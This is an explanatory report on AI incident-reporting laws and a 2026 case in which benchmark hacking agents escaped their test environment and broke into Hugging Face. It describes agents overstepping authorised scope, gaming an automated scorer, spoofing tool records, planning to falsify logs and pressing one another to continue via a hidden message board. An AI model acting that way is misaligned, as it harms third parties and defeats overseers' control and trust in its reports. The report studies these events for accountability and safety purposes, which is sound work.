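AI developers now have some legal duties to report incidents. The EU AI Act places different reporting duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models and on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment. California's SB 53 requires reports from developers of frontier models, which are those trained with the most computing power, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027.

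| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models (since August 2025) | A serious incident: death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
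| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (main duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028) | The same | Usually 15 days at most; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | A critical safety incident: death or injury from loss of control of a model or from tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; the reports are exempt from public-records requests |
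| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Largely the same events as in California | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Unlike the FAA, none of these laws waives penalties in return for a prompt report. California protects some employees from retaliation if they disclose serious risks, but a company that reports an incident still gives the authorities information that they could use against it.

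The triggers also depend mostly on serious harm, while aviation's confidential system collects mainly near misses. The reports they require would not include the agent that deleted Emily's promotional emails or the firm's $90,000 loss. Such triggers make sense for alerting the authorities to emergencies, but they are a poor way to learn how often agents exceed their authority or to notice a fault before it causes serious damage.

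### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was a much larger case of agents exceeding their authority. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Each agent had to use a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, and had permission to attack only its own target. Some agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

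The excess footprint was large. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem to concern ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was the developer, deployer and principal, so nobody had to divide responsibility among several AI companies, as in the backup case.

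Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company worked out by itself, from a log of more than 17,000 events, the timeline and which credentials the intruder had touched. The company recognised that an autonomous agent system was responsible but did not know which model the system used. It suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an open-weight model without any. The disclosure does not mention the possibility that a developer's own test had gone wrong.

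The company first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It used an open-weight model on its own computers instead. A victim without the staff or hardware to do this would have found the log much harder to analyse.

The two companies traced the intrusion to OpenAI by comparing records. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the incident had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to unusual activity on their own systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.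 OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement the next day.

This is unusually good evidence because each company collected its half separately. But it also depended on OpenAI being willing to share what it found. The server name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, but an intruder trying to hide its involvement would not have called to compare credentials.

### Reconstructing the conduct of 1,200 agents

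OpenAI asked two outside organisations to study how the agents had behaved: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days that three investigators spent working at OpenAI's offices. Their main sources were a copy of an unsanctioned message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents, which were supposed to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the board. The transcripts included each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.

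The investigators linked messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. The transcripts lacked exact times for individual actions, so they estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

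They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. One agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and found a way to extract data from the company's servers the next morning. Another became able to run commands there that afternoon and became one of the main coordinators.

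The board had developed a division of labour before the attack began. One agent had handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents had passed on parts of those assignments. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with that agent.

Dividing blame among these agents would achieve little as a sanction, because nearly all were copies of one model that OpenAI has since shut down. The reconstruction is more useful for correction, because it suggests that testing agents one at a time would have missed part of the problem. Many agents took on work for the group that did not help them with their own tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused because it doubted it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems, after which another agent posted "GO" and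 gave it six minutes.

### Judging the agents' motives

In its first account, OpenAI said that the agents had broken in to obtain test solutions. METR's investigators think most of them were instead looking for a way to fool an automated scorer. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had worked out how to produce the correct flag without using the specified flaw, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face.

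The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label the reasons that appeared there. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure for the group | 66 |
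| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting its target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two leading reasons overlap. METR's reading is still more convincing than OpenAI's first one, because it explains why agents that already had the right answer kept going. In its August account, OpenAI makes the same point and adds that its version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained the flag, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

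Hiding the answers better might have been enough if the agents had only been looking for answers, but if they were trying to get credit for impossible tasks, OpenAI should also remove those tasks or let agents report that a task cannot be done. OpenAI's figures support the second explanation. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

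Blame depends more on whether the agents recognised that they were exceeding their authority. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found strong evidence that agents often recognised such behaviour as unintended, and found none in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. That rules out a simple misunderstanding of the scope, at least for the agents sampled, but it is not evidence of malice. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

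An agent's later explanation of its conduct is weak evidence, but these chains of thought are somewhat better because the agents wrote them while deciding what to do. Some agents even wrote out plans to falsify the record of their actions, apparently without trying to disguise their reasoning. METR suggests that they may be this frank because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. If so, this resembles NASA's confidential reporting system, where pilots are candid because the regulator cannot use their reports to punish them. OpenAI now plans to monitor chains of thought much more widely, and they could become less frank if it also trained its models on what the monitors find.

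### What the investigators could not settle

The agents had altered some of the evidence. At least 96 of the transcripts contained spoofed tool calls, in which a tool appeared to do one thing while it did another. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They could not rule out subtler ones, and their automated search missed at least one alteration they knew about. The message board may also have changed, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that stored it, but the investigators considered this unlikely.

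OpenAI's technical report states that no observed attempt to manipulate tool records affected the logs shown to the company's graders and monitors. But METR found altered results in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs or runs.

The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They had little choice, with so many long transcripts and only six days. But the model made mistakes that took them some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-sounding description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive, and when the investigators asked for a second review,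 the reviewing agent suggested that the summary might have overstated how serious the incident was.

METR found no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. The investigation also appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, where a commenter argued that this method would fail completely if the models were conspiring. The commenter is right, although the investigators checked some findings by hand. The summaries they complained about were too lenient towards the agents, so the errors they caught give little reason to think that the report exaggerates the agents' misconduct.

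The same commenter objected that the investigators could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers had no access either. Locking the model away was a sensible precaution, but nobody could then test a suspected cause by replaying a run with a correction.

The role of training is the largest open question. METR's investigation did not cover it, so the only evidence comes from OpenAI's review of its own training runs. In one example, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during training that contributed to the research model, and that unauthorised communication between agents became more serious.

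OpenAI says only that rewarding such behaviour "may have contributed" to the incident, and the evidence supports little more than that. Both trends came before the attack, but nobody has compared the model with one trained without those rewards. OpenAI also has an interest in the answer, because a fault in training would reflect badly on how it develops its models in general, while its technical report attributes the incident to a rare combination of events.

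### Admissions as evidence

OpenAI's technical report discloses warnings that the company missed. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack began within days. Axios put these warnings in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

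Other developers can learn a lot from this account, but a lawyer for Hugging Face could also use it against OpenAI. In a negligence claim, a warning in late May would be strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable, and no rule like the one for air accident reports would keep OpenAI's own statements out of court. American evidence law generally prevents a claimant from using later repairs to prove negligence, but many courts do not extend that protection to a company's analysis of what went wrong.

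A company in this position therefore has good reason to involve lawyers early. OpenAI says that outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, were "retained to assist counsel". Companies often do this so they can claim legal privilege over the experts' work, although OpenAI has not said this was its reason. The arrangement gives a company more control over what others see, though the company can still publish what it learns.

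The reporting laws might not have required any of this to become public. Nobody died or was physically injured, so a report in California would have depended on the provision about deceiving a developer. The agents directed their deception mainly at an automated scorer, and lawyers could argue about whether it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. In the EU, the intrusion might not count as serious harm to property, and the research model was not on the market. The near misses in May and June would have been even less likely to trigger a report.

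### Sanctions and voluntary correction

OpenAI itself chose almost everything that has happened to it since the attack. It shut down ExploitGym, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It also delayed other work, although the delays were expensive and no forum imposed them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

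OpenAI has also revised its rules for responding to alerts. Its monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, the staff called in are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Under that rule, the uncertainty on 27 June would have been a reason to stop the run. In August, OpenAI was still preparing other parts of the plan, including a written decision about who has the power to stop an evaluation.

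OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the relevant activity more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved the monitors used in its review, and METR did not assess the planned corrections. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after its agents had probed US government websites. The July corrections had evidently not removed the underlying problem, although some of the conduct that led to the second pause dated from the summer.

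Sanctions have been much slower to come. By early October 2026, no authority had announced a penalty or criminal charge over the intrusion, and neither company had announced any compensation. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for cybersecurity defenders, which is useful but is not an admission of liability.

Two official inquiries could go further. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into the intrusion in September, shortly before he announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. A Senate inquiry can demand documents and embarrass a company publicly, but it cannot impose fines.

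Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI was responsible. Schneier on Security asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the case to the Morris worm, a program that escaped its author's control and disabled thousands of computers in 1988. Its author, Robert Morris, was convicted under the same statute. A difference in intent weakens the comparison. Morris deliberately sent his program into other people's computers and misjudged only how much damage it would do, whereas nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended any access to Hugging Face. A civil claim for negligence would not require proof of intent.

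### METR's call for independent investigations

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR proposed a standard procedure for such cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, developers would systematically record incidents in which agents act against their users' intentions and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review these investigations. The researchers would try to establish what the agents were aiming at, how training had produced that aim, and whether the planned corrections would work.

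METR had already documented 44 such incidents in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. (These are not the 44 real cases behind AuthorizationBench.) They include agents that broke out of test environments, gave themselves extra permissions or faked results. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and on what it did to avoid detection. Neither rating depends on how much damage the agent did, so the collection can include the near misses that reporting laws leave out. But incidents found in this way do not show how common such conduct is.

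METR's own investigation at OpenAI fell well short of what it had proposed.

| Access that METR wants | What its investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Permission to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to recreate events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
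| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None; training was out of scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it would also like shorter ones that publish the basic facts quickly. The work at OpenAI was closer to a shorter investigation. OpenAI was more cooperative than the table suggests, since it twice invited the investigators back when they found gaps in the data. But it chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information from their report.

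METR took no payment for the work but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. The investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Air accident investigators have less reason to worry about this, because federal law lets the National Transportation Safety Board investigate a crash whether or not the airline agrees.
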